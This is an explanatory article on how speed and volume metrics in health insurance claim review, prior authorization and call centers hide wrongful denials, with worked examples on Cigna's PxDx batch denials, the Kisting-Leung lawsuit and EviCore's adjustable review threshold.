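# AI in claim review, prior authorization and customer service: what the performance metrics hide and who catches the harm

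## How claim review and customer service are measured, and what the measures miss

In claim review, a health insurer decides whether to pay for treatment a patient has already received. In prior authorization, the insurer decides before treatment. For many treatments in the United States, a doctor must get this approval first or the plan will not cover them. Both resemble customer service at a bank or an airline, because staff handle many short, roughly similar cases and managers judge them by speed, cost and volume. Managers used these measures long before AI was introduced.

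Insurers used simple decision trees to approve treatments well before the present wave of AI, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) from KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy. State insurance regulators recently surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states and found that 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that include prior authorization. Companies in many industries have also put chatbots in front of their call centers. Measures of speed, cost and volume don't show whether the customer or patient got the right answer. An insurer can wrongly refuse a scan and still have good figures for speed and cost.

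### The path of a claim

When a doctor orders an MRI scan of a patient's knee, the doctor's office checks whether the patient's plan requires prior authorization. If it does, the office sends a request to the insurer or its review contractor. The request includes codes for the diagnosis and the procedure, and usually notes from the medical record. Typically, software first compares the request with the plan's rules and immediately approves simple cases. A nurse or another reviewer handles the rest and passes likely refusals to a physician who works for the insurer or the contractor.

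After the scan, the clinic submits a claim, and a second round of software and reviewers decides whether to pay and how much. Long hospital or nursing home stays add a third kind of decision, called concurrent review, in which the insurer repeatedly decides whether to keep paying while the patient is still there.

Some refusals are administrative, made because the plan excludes the service or the form lacks a code. Others are based on medical necessity, a standard set by the plan or by law that care must meet to be covered. Applying that standard requires a judgment about the individual patient's condition. Either kind of refusal is a wrongful denial if the plan's coverage rules required approval or payment.

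The U.S. Department of Labor's 2018 guide for workers, *Filing a Claim for Your Health Benefits*, sets out the deadlines for private employers' health plans. A plan has 72 hours to decide an urgent request, 15 days for a non-urgent request made before treatment and 30 days for a claim submitted afterwards, with extensions in some circumstances. The 72-hour limit also applies to insurers under the Affordable Care Act's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). A denial notice must give specific reasons and cite the plan provision behind them. If the plan denies a claim because the treatment wasn't medically necessary, it must explain the clinical judgment or offer to explain it free of charge.

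The patient then has at least 180 days to appeal. The appeal must go to someone who is neither the first reviewer nor that reviewer's subordinate, and that person must give the first decision no weight. If the plan still refuses, most patients with private coverage can ask for external review, a decision by a reviewer who does not work for the insurer, and they can also go to court. Few patients appeal at all. The deadlines cover only how quickly the plan answers, so a wrong answer on day ten still meets a fifteen-day deadline.

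### Who pays, and who may refuse

An American's rights in this process depend on where the coverage comes from. When people buy their own insurance, or their employer buys a policy for them, the insurer pays for their care. State law governs those policies, on top of a federal minimum of appeal rights. Many employers instead run a self-funded plan, in which they pay the medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to administer them. Workers may carry the same insurer's card under either arrangement and never learn which one they have.

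The difference matters in law because ERISA, the 1974 US law governing employer benefit plans, preempts, or overrides, most state insurance law for self-funded plans. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, KFF notes, so a state's new restrictions on AI in claim review may not protect them. ERISA also generally limits what members can recover in a lawsuit to the benefit the plan owed them.

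Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, comes in two forms. Traditional Medicare is the government's own insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private, and the government pays them a set amount per member to provide Medicare benefits, so a plan that spends less on care has more left over. Doctors must ask for approval in advance far more often under Medicare Advantage. Its insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, about 1.7 per member, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Traditional Medicare decided about 628,000 in that fiscal year, or two for every hundred people, because it required approval for only a few services, including certain outpatient procedures, non-emergency ambulance rides and some medical equipment.

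Traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of its requests, compared with 7.7% for private plans. This is weak evidence that traditional Medicare is stricter, because the government had picked many of the services it reviews on the suspicion that doctors and suppliers overused them. Private plans require approval for a much wider range of services.

A comparison between private insurers has the same problem. UnitedHealth Group's Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 12.8% of requests, and Elevance Health's denied 4.2%. But Elevance decided 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0, so each company denied about 13 requests per hundred members. The denial rate, probably the most quoted number in this field, falls whenever an insurer requires approval for more things that it nearly always approves.

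Rules on who may issue a denial also vary. In Medicare Advantage, a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and a plan may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. Illinois reserves such denials for a "clinical peer". Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Under the U.S. Department of Labor guide, employer plans must consult a qualified medical professional on appeal, but not for the first decision. Rules like these establish who must decide, but whoever sets that person's workload determines how many minutes they can give each case.

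### What a call center counts

After a refusal, a patient will often phone the insurer, where customer service is measured by different metrics. One is average handle time, the mean time an agent spends on one customer contact, usually including holds and the notes afterwards. Rewarding short times will reduce the average, but partly because some agents will transfer difficult callers or rush them off the phone. A customer who calls back is then counted as a new contact, so two four-minute calls that settle nothing can produce a lower average than one nine-minute call that fixes the problem.

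Companies measure chatbots and phone menus by containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human agent. A customer who gives up counts the same as one who got an answer. Satisfaction scores come from customers themselves, but only some fill in the survey, and a person who hung up partway through may never receive it. A company can accurately report short calls, high containment and satisfied respondents without knowing how many problems it solved.

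### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the 1970s describe what happens to numbers like these once people's jobs depend on them. The first came from Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. His *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, examined the trouble that followed a 1971 change in British monetary management. The 1975 paper held that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes", as quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not Goodhart's. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry from a group that promotes open research, credits it to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

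The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated the law that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the work it should monitor. This damage to the work goes beyond Goodhart's sentence, which covers only the loss of information. In one of Campbell's examples, which is close to claim review, an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff responded with quick interviews that did little for job seekers.

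Campbell also cared about who notices when a measure is gamed. In Texarkana, contractors who taught struggling schoolchildren were paid according to the children's gains on a test, and they taught the answers to questions on that test. The rising scores could not reveal this, but an outside evaluator discovered it. Campbell advised studying how people uncover such problems and building those methods into institutions.

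Measurement is still useful, since a medical office with no deadlines would also hurt patients. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the failure as a matter of degree, in which people push a metric that can improve a system so hard that pushing further achieves nothing or does harm.

### Effort that nobody measures

An honest reviewer may let quality slip simply because there isn't enough time in the day, so "corruption" is too strong a word for much of what happens in claim review. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled the economics of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), and their model has been the standard account since.

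An employer wants two things from a worker, such as many finished cases and careful decisions. The worker puts effort t₁ into the first and t₂ into the second. The employer benefits from both but can observe only t₁, with some random error. The worker finds each additional unit of effort harder than the last. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per unit of measured output.

The worker puts more effort into the measured task until the extra bonus no longer outweighs the extra strain. A higher bonus rate (α) therefore raises effort on that task (t₁). The effect on effort on the other task (t₂) depends on whether the two compete for the same time and energy. If they do, more work on the first makes further work on the second more tiring, so the worker cuts back on the second without being told to.

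The employer has to allow for that drain. When the measure of the first task is perfectly accurate, the best bonus rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of additional effort on that same task. The term after the minus sign is the value of the careful work that the bonus drives out. If it equals B₁, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer values the measured output and can measure it without error. If it is larger, the employer does best to penalize measured output. If the measure has random error and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus shrinks further.

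Holmstrom and Milgrom then take the extreme case in which the worker has a single pool of attention to divide among tasks. They assume that people will work up to some limit without a bonus because they don't mind the work or even enjoy it. A worker on a fixed wage puts in that much effort and, having no stake in how it is divided, follows the employer's wishes. If the employer adds any bonus for one task, the worker shifts all attention to it. Their example is a home remodeling contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured effort, the best contract is a flat fee, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk.

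The result doesn't always hold. C₁₂ can be negative, meaning that doing one task makes the other easier, and then a bonus on the measured task raises effort on both. For example, a reviewer who learns a set of guidelines thoroughly might become both faster and more accurate. Employers can also keep the bonus and monitor quality separately, as factories that pay by the piece often do, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Splitting the work this way is difficult in claim review, because speed and care both depend on how a reviewer uses the same time on the same file.

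As an illustration, suppose a physician who signs off on proposed denials works 480 minutes a day, and a careful review takes 12 minutes while a signature alone takes 1. With no target, the physician has time for 40 careful reviews a day. If the daily target is N cases, and c of them get a careful review while the rest get only a signature, the work takes 12c + (N − c) minutes. To fit this into 480 minutes, c can be at most (480 − N) / 11, rounded down.

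| Daily target | Careful reviews, at most | Bare signatures | Share reviewed carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 38 | 22 | 63% |
| 240 | 21 | 219 | 9% |
| 480 | 0 | 480 | 0% |

At a target of 480, even the most conscientious doctor reads nothing, so the result in this example doesn't depend on laziness, a bonus or a bad motive. The dashboard still records a physician's decision on every case in all three rows.

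### What it would mean for automation to make this worse

Everything in that example could also happen with paper forms, so the test has to compare the same role, under the same metric, before and after automation. Automation amplifies metric gaming if it increases hidden harm, which is harm the metric does not record, such as a wrongful denial that looks like a closed case. The baseline is what people did before, with their usual haste, rather than what an ideal reviewer would have done. A bad automated system does not by itself prove amplification, because the office it replaced may have been as bad.

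The definition keeps the metric the same in the comparison, but the target can change. If software lets a manager demand 480 decisions where 60 used to be the practical limit, the harm from the higher target counts as harm from automation. Harm per decision can also fall while total harm rises, if the number of decisions grows fast enough, so anyone making the comparison has to state which they mean. Getting the evidence is harder, because someone whose work the metric doesn't measure has to re-examine decisions from before and after the change, and an office that never checked its old decisions may have no baseline.

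Automation might amplify the harm in several ways, most obviously by making decisions faster and less expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result falls far more slowly because it depends on human time. As the gap grows, firms find it profitable to deploy systems whose output nobody has verified, and that output can meet the measured target without doing what people wanted. The argument is theoretical, and the example of the 480-minute day suggests that the harm also depends on how many decisions the physician is required to make. Suppose software cuts the time for a bare signature from one minute to six seconds. If the target stays at 240, the physician has time for 38 careful reviews, up from 21. But the software also makes it possible to raise the target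 to 4,800, which would leave no time for careful reviews.

Automation can also remove discretion. People working to a target still sometimes spend extra time on a case that bothers them and accept the worse score, which is the unpaid effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Software that assigns cases, times them and proposes the answer leaves less room for that. It may also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. A faulty rule in a program can also harm more patients than one careless reviewer, because it applies to every member whose case fits it.

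The last route is a target built into the software itself, as when someone tunes the cutoff for automatic approval to reach a savings goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously (2025)*, a paper on the limits of optimizing general-purpose AI, says that if a proxy omits features that matter, optimizing it can, in the worst case, do arbitrarily large damage to those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. How far this applies to an insurer depends on how hard anyone is optimizing. A fixed list of billing codes involves no optimization unless someone edits the list to improve the proxy.

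The opposite hypothesis, that software may prevent harm just by applying a good rule consistently, deserves equal weight. Suppose 5% of the proposed denials in the example are wrongful and a careful review catches every one. At a target of 240, the 219 denials signed without review would include about 11 wrongful ones a day. If better software cut the error rate to 2%, a physician who signed all 480 unread would let through about 10, so patients would be slightly better off than before.

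Software can also keep complete records of the time and rule behind each decision, whereas a tired reviewer's inattention leaves no trace. Auditors and courts can use these records if someone obtains them. AI may also make checking easier. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI (2026)* argues this for scientific publishing, saying that earlier accounts of how bad incentives spread treated the human capacity to check as fixed, and that AI could change it. Patients and doctors already use AI to draft appeals, as KFF describes, which makes denials easier to challenge from outside. Catalini and colleagues are skeptical of AI as a check on AI, because two systems with the same blind spots will reach the same wrong answers.

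A higher case target can also cancel the benefit of faster checking. Suppose a physician has eight hours to review 240 cases and spends one minute on each case that doesn't get a careful review. If software that assembles the medical file cuts a careful review from 12 minutes to 4, the physician can carefully review 80 cases instead of 21. If the manager then raises the target to 420 cases, the physician can carefully review only 20.

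## Cigna's PxDx system and denials signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, adopted a claim review process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", in the early 2010s. Company doctors used it to refuse payment for low-cost tests and treatments in batches. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum made it widely known in March 2023 with *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which drew on internal company records and interviews with former employees. Cigna disputes much of the article.

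### How a batch denial worked

Cigna drew up a list of procedures and, for each, the diagnoses for which it would pay. For each claim for a listed procedure, software compared the procedure and diagnosis codes with the list. The software approved payment if the codes matched, and otherwise flagged the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that medical directors signed these denials electronically, many at once, without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

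PxDx is a lookup table that people wrote by hand, and nothing in the process learns from data. It predates the current wave of AI by about a decade. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted that it had used the process to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. In ordinary computing terms, a lookup rule is a very simple algorithm. The main dispute is whether a doctor who signs a computer's output has made a medical decision. The label matters little to that question, which would be the same if a neural network had produced the output.

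Cigna's letters told patients that their care was not medically necessary. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed the doctor's signature on these denials. Medicare and Medicaid (the public program for people with low incomes) also use software that automatically blocks payment for wrongly coded claims, but that software does not reject claims on medical grounds.

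Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team created the list, said that PxDx denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He said that having doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. Another former official who helped conceive the program recalled worrying that it fell into a legal gray zone, but Cigna's lawyers approved it.

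Muney also said his group had built a similar system earlier at UnitedHealthcare, Cigna's larger rival. UnitedHealthcare told ProPublica that its technology makes fast coverage decisions in compliance with the law, but did not directly say whether it has such a system.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to the internal records. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. Two others handled more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 in the same months.

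The physician in the earlier example needed 12 minutes for a careful review. At that speed, one person working full time would have needed about 12 years to review Dopke's 121,000 claims. As in that example, even a diligent reviewer could not have checked every claim carefully in the time available.

The scorecard measured volume, not whether denials were correct. ProPublica did not report that Cigna tied doctors' pay to the scorecard. Former Cigna doctors said the numbers in the spreadsheet counted denials, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them. Cigna has since said in court that the 1.2-second average is inaccurate, but it has not yet given its own figure in the public filings.

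One of Dopke's denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain. In the fall of 2021, van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, even though finding a deficiency requires a test. Van Terheyden then asked for external review. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test "medically necessary and appropriate", and Cigna eventually paid.

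The external reviewer corrected van Terheyden's bill, but had only that file and could not have known that Dopke had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. An appeal gives one decision a careful review, but if the former employees are right, the problem with PxDx was that Cigna decided claims in batches.

### Why small denials became worth making

Denying a claim the traditional way, through a nurse and then a medical director, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna used to pay for them without review. PxDx removed most of the cost of denying these claims.

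A simple formula, which is not Cigna's own, makes the incentive clearer. Suppose an insurer refuses a bill of p dollars. Issuing the denial costs d, a share a of patients appeal, each appeal costs h to handle, and a share r of the appeals succeed. The insurer's expected gain from the denial is

G = p(1 − a × r) − d − a × h

In one corporate document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The table applies the formula to a $200 test. It assumes that an appeal and a manual denial each cost $300 to handle and that a batch denial costs $1.

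| Type of denial | Share who appeal | Gain if every appeal succeeds | Gain if no appeal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5% | −$125 | −$115 |
| Batch | 5% | $174 | $184 |
| Batch | 50% | −$51 | $49 |

With manual review, the insurer loses money by refusing even a test that the plan doesn't cover, so it pays for everything. Refusing nearly any claim becomes profitable when denials are signed in batches and few patients appeal. If every appeal of a wrong denial succeeds and every appeal of a right one fails, an insurer whose denials are all wrong earns just $10 less per claim than one whose denials are all right. Accuracy affects whether denials are profitable only when many patients appeal, as in the bottom row, where wrong denials lose money and right ones still make money.

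Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, described the same reasoning to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" His remark describes the incentive but doesn't establish that Cigna filled its list with bad rules. Muney said the aim was to stop paying for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that the policy let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

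A 2014 presentation records one decision about the list. Cigna was then paying every claim for autonomic nervous system testing, a noninvasive check for nerve damage that takes about an hour and costs a few hundred dollars. Its officials estimated that adding the test to PxDx would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. They acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience" and might raise patients' out-of-pocket costs. Cigna added the test and from then on paid for it only for certain conditions.

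The estimated saving of $2.4 million from 17,800 denials comes to about $135 per denial. If each manual denial cost even $200, issuing them all manually would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving. At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor could sign all of them in about six hours. Cigna's staff weighed this change to the list partly by how much it would save.

Software often reduces the work of making an existing decision, but for the nerve test, PxDx introduced decisions that nobody had been making. Cigna had previously paid every claim for the test, so no patient could be wrongly denied. Against that baseline, every wrongful denial of the test through PxDx was additional harm, even if the list was more accurate than a hurried doctor would have been. Under the old policy, though, Cigna was presumably paying for some tests that its plans did not cover, with money from premiums and employers'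 budgets. How that expense compares with the harm from PxDx depends on the share of its denials that were wrongful, which nobody has published.

### Cigna's defense

Cigna told ProPublica that it had created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings" and that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also stressed that PxDx does not affect care, because the review takes place after treatment and determines only whether the insurer pays.

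That last point is accurate, and it separates PxDx from prior authorization. But a patient may still have to pay the bill, and could reasonably hesitate before having the same test again. The claim about speed is harder to assess because it is unclear how many claims PxDx approved. The system may well have sped up payment for services that Cigna used to check by hand. But faster payment can't explain using PxDx for the nerve test, since Cigna already paid for that test in every case without review. Howrigon made this objection more broadly: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't."

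Cigna gave a fuller defense in a court filing it submitted with the plaintiffs, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and approved the denial only if they agreed. Cigna said each review could be quick because experts had already done the slow part of the work when they wrote evidence-based coverage policies. It added that the denial letters gave the reason and explained how to appeal, and that its doctors would reverse a denial when they received evidence of medical necessity.

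If a plan covers a test for six diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may not need long to see the mismatch. But a claim form contains little information about the patient. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender, so a medical director could confirm that the codes didn't match but couldn't tell whether the patient was an exception.

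Cigna also argues that many patients lost nothing. Most of its contracts with in-network doctors bar them from billing the patient for what Cigna refuses to pay. Under those contracts, the doctor or clinic bears the cost, even when the plan should have paid.

### A decade before anyone outside noticed

Cigna adopted PxDx roughly ten years before an article exposed it, and the exposure depended on leaked records and former employees. Regulators then responded quickly. Maryland's insurance regulator saw "some red flags" and said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, said that he and colleagues in other states were searching their records for customer complaints that seemed to describe automatic denials, according to ProPublica's follow-up reporting. If the records held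 such complaints, regulators had received evidence of the practice without recognizing the pattern.

Two organizations that accredit health insurers opened investigations, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for documents. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, asked how many claims each medical director had denied through PxDx and how often patients appealed and won. Those numbers would help, but a reversal rate covers only the denials that someone appealed.

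Cigna welcomed the chance to explain itself to regulators and objected to four points in the original article. For example, it said the article wrongly implied that Cigna had kept billions of dollars in savings, and that it had passed any savings on to clients. The billions figure came from Muney. Cigna did not provide evidence of how much it saved or clients received.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

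Four months after the article, patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in federal court in California. By 2024 the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, had six named plaintiffs, who sought the benefits Cigna had refused to pay and accused it of breaching its duty as an ERISA fiduciary (someone who must run a benefit plan in its members' interest and follow its terms) and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law.

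In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally accepts the plaintiffs' allegations as true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling therefore does not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim, or that any denial was wrong.

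The judge, Dale Drozd, did look at evidence on one point, whether Cigna had used PxDx to deny the plaintiffs' claims. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company sends patients a separate letter for every PxDx denial, and that it had sent none for the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is still named. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence. The judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had played no part in these three denials, and dismissed the three plaintiffs' claims about the process. Half the people who sued over PxDx had apparently been wrong about how Cigna denied their claims, which suggests that patients can see little of the process.

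The claim for unpaid benefits failed for all six plaintiffs because none had identified a specific plan term entitling them to the service. Kisting-Leung cited a Cigna coverage policy that treated an ultrasound like hers as medically necessary in some circumstances. The judge held that this policy was Cigna's own guideline, not the plan itself. The plaintiffs could have amended their complaint but chose not to.

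The fiduciary claim survived for the other three plaintiffs. According to the complaint, their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. The judge called it an abuse of discretion to read the plans as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Newer state laws on human review of AI denials may raise a similar question: whether signing denials in batches counts as human review.

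For one of the three, Randall Rentsch, the time limits on two legal claims ran out before ProPublica's article appeared. Cigna denied his insurance claim in February 2018. The plan allowed three years to sue for benefits, and the state-law claim expired after four. The fiduciary claim remained because ERISA's shorter three-year limit for such claims starts only when a person actually knows of the violation. Rentsch says he learned of it in March 2023, when he read the article, though the complaint also mentions a 2016 denial letter that named PxDx. Cigna denies having sent that letter.

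The case narrowed again in August 2026, when the parties agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to drop Abdulhussein Abbas as a plaintiff. The court confirmed this the next day in a *Minute Order* (2026). Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remain as plaintiffs, and only Dababneh still has a claim under California law.

The lawyers share evidence with a second proposed class action, *Snyder v. Cigna*, which patients filed in Connecticut in November 2023. Cigna asked that court to dismiss the suit as well, arguing that it relied on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). In the California case, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses testify only once for both suits, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). If anyone outside the company learns how accurate PxDx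 was, it will probably be from these documents and testimony.

Under the schedule in that August 2026 filing, the plaintiffs had until October 29, 2026 to ask the judge to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Georgetown Law's list of the major filings ends in August, so it doesn't show whether they did. Cigna's reply is due in January 2027 and the plaintiffs' final brief in March, so a decision on the class is unlikely before spring. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four and a half years after the article.

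The plaintiffs argue that a single trial can judge the process because Cigna applied it to everyone. Cigna responds that each test has its own coverage policy, that only some members appealed, and that many never received a bill. It has won with a similar argument before, in a suit over medical equipment prices. The judge refused to certify a class because Cigna's actions might have been permissible for some members and not for others, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna beats class-action bid alleging it overcharged for medical equipment*.

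### What a patient can win under ERISA

The class matters because ERISA lets an individual patient sue for little beyond the unpaid benefit. The law also allows "appropriate equitable relief", meaning the remedies courts of equity traditionally gave, such as an order to stop a practice. That excludes ordinary damages for pain, lost income or a worsened illness.

A patient denied coverage for a $350 blood test can usually recover at most $350, perhaps with interest and legal fees, and few lawyers would take such a case on its own. An insurer that loses pays roughly what it would have paid had it approved the claim. In the formula above, a successful lawsuit therefore counts as one more successful appeal. Without an added penalty, denials that are inexpensive to issue stay profitable when few patients challenge them. An order to change the process would affect far more money, and the court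 confirmed that the remaining plaintiffs may seek one.

State law might offer more, but ERISA preempts any state law that "relates to" an employee benefit plan. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held that ERISA preempted a wrongful-death suit over an insurer's refusal to cover an inhaler for a man with asthma (KKLP Marketing, 2025, *ERISA Preempts Wrongful Death Action Based on Denial of Inhaler to Asthmatic*).

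State laws that regulate insurance are exempt from ordinary ERISA preemption, which is why the California claim in Kisting-Leung survived. California allows only a licensed physician or another licensed, competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. To count as insurance regulation, a state law must be directed specifically at the insurance business and substantially affect how insurer and customer share risk. The district court found that California's rule does both. Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in return for letting someone or something else judge medical necessity, and the rule probably leads insurers to pay more claims. Cigna did not argue complete preemption, which bars state claims that duplicate or add to ERISA's own remedies, so the judge did not decide that question, and another insurer could raise it. The exemption also offers little protection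 to workers in self-funded plans.

### Regulating the software as a product

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, has proposed a way around this. Her article *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, due out in 2027, argues that states should regulate the software that makes coverage decisions the way the federal government regulates high-risk medical devices. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes the plan admiringly. Vendors would have to validate an algorithm before anyone could use it, and regulators would keep monitoring it afterwards. Patients would get enough information to support an appeal and could sue over violations. New state offices, staffed with data scientists, statisticians, health researchers and civil rights lawyers, would enforce the rules instead of insurance commissioners.

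Oliva argues that ERISA preempts laws about benefit plans, while a product rule applies to the software vendor, whoever the buyer is. States already regulate pharmacies and tax employers, and benefit plans have to accept the effects of both. Oliva concedes that preemption doctrine is unpredictable and that courts could reject the argument for self-funded plans. Even then, Oliva says, the rules would cover Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans, church and local government plans, and policies that employers buy from insurers.

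The proposed statute is aimed at vendors of algorithms, but Cigna developed the PxDx list itself and says it isn't an algorithm. To cover PxDx, the statute would need a definition broad enough to include a lookup table that an insurer builds for its own use. If it did apply, validation would check flagged claims against patients' records to count how many the plan should have paid, a check missing from a decade of scorecards. Each test added to the list would require a new check because it changes which claims the software flags.

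### Employers who say UnitedHealth paid too much

An administrator can also fail by approving claims it should deny. In October 2026, six large employers (Kraft Heinz, Whirlpool, Ralph Lauren, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers) sued UnitedHealth (Goforth, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, others sue UnitedHealth for alleged improper handling of claims*). They had hired it to run their self-funded plans. They allege that it routinely approved false, fraudulent and inflated medical claims at the plans' expense while collecting undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). No trial has tested these allegations.

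If the employers are right, the hidden harm is the opposite of the one Cigna's patients describe, because the administrator pays claims it should deny. Prompt payment pleases doctors and patients and scores well on speed, but the employer may not learn for years that it paid money it didn't owe. A list like PxDx is one way to catch such payments, so Muney's defense of it deserves some weight. An administrator couldn't satisfy either side just by changing how often it denies claims, because a denial rate doesn't distinguish a fraudulent bill from van Terheyden's blood test.

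Employers have also had difficulty in court. In an earlier Virginia case, an employer accused its plan's administrator of paying some claims twice and paying others at more than the provider had billed. The two sides agreed in February 2026 to end the suit permanently, according to Mealey's *Suit Against Health Plan's Third-Party Administrator Is Voluntarily Dismissed* (2026).

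## EviCore and the adjustable threshold for reviewing requests

Many insurers hire outside companies to decide prior authorization requests for scans and specialized treatments. EviCore, the largest of these companies, formed in a 2014 merger and has belonged to Cigna since 2018. It works for more than 100 insurers, including Cigna's rivals UnitedHealthcare and Aetna, and its decisions affect about 100 million people. In October 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of EviCore that drew on internal documents, company data and dozens of interviews, nearly all anonymous. The investigation described how EviCore could change the number of denials without changing any medical guideline.

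### The dial

A doctor's office enters data about the patient and the treatment. EviCore's software scores how likely the request is to be approved and approves it immediately if the score is high enough. Other requests go to EviCore's nurses and doctors, who compare them with the company's guidelines. The software cannot deny a request, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the threshold for review, which some insiders called "the dial". The company could send staff only the requests that scored below 75% if it wanted fewer denials, or everything below 95% if it wanted more. The software would immediately approve a request that scored 85% at the lower threshold, but at the higher one the request would go to a reviewer, who might refuse it.

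One former employee said Aetna and Cigna had both asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to staff. Aetna did not say directly whether it used such plans, but said it never automates medical necessity denials. Cigna did not answer the question. Insurers could also ask for fewer denials when doctors or employers complained. Former employees said that when EviCore wasn't saving its clients enough money to show its value, it sometimes adjusted the threshold without telling them.

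A Cigna spokesperson, responding for EviCore, said the company used algorithms in some programs "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care". The spokesperson also said that the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers, and that EviCore does not interpret its guidelines differently for different clients. None of this contradicts the former employees' account of the dial, because EviCore could change the threshold without speaking to a reviewer or editing a guideline.

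### An invented example with 10,000 requests

In this invented example, a review company receives 10,000 requests, of which 8,000 score at least 75% and 5,000 score at least 95%. Staff deny a quarter of the requests they see.

| Threshold | Approved at once | Sent to staff | Denied by staff | Share of all requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 12.5% |

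The higher threshold produces 750 more denials. A clinician makes every one of them, and the software denies nothing.

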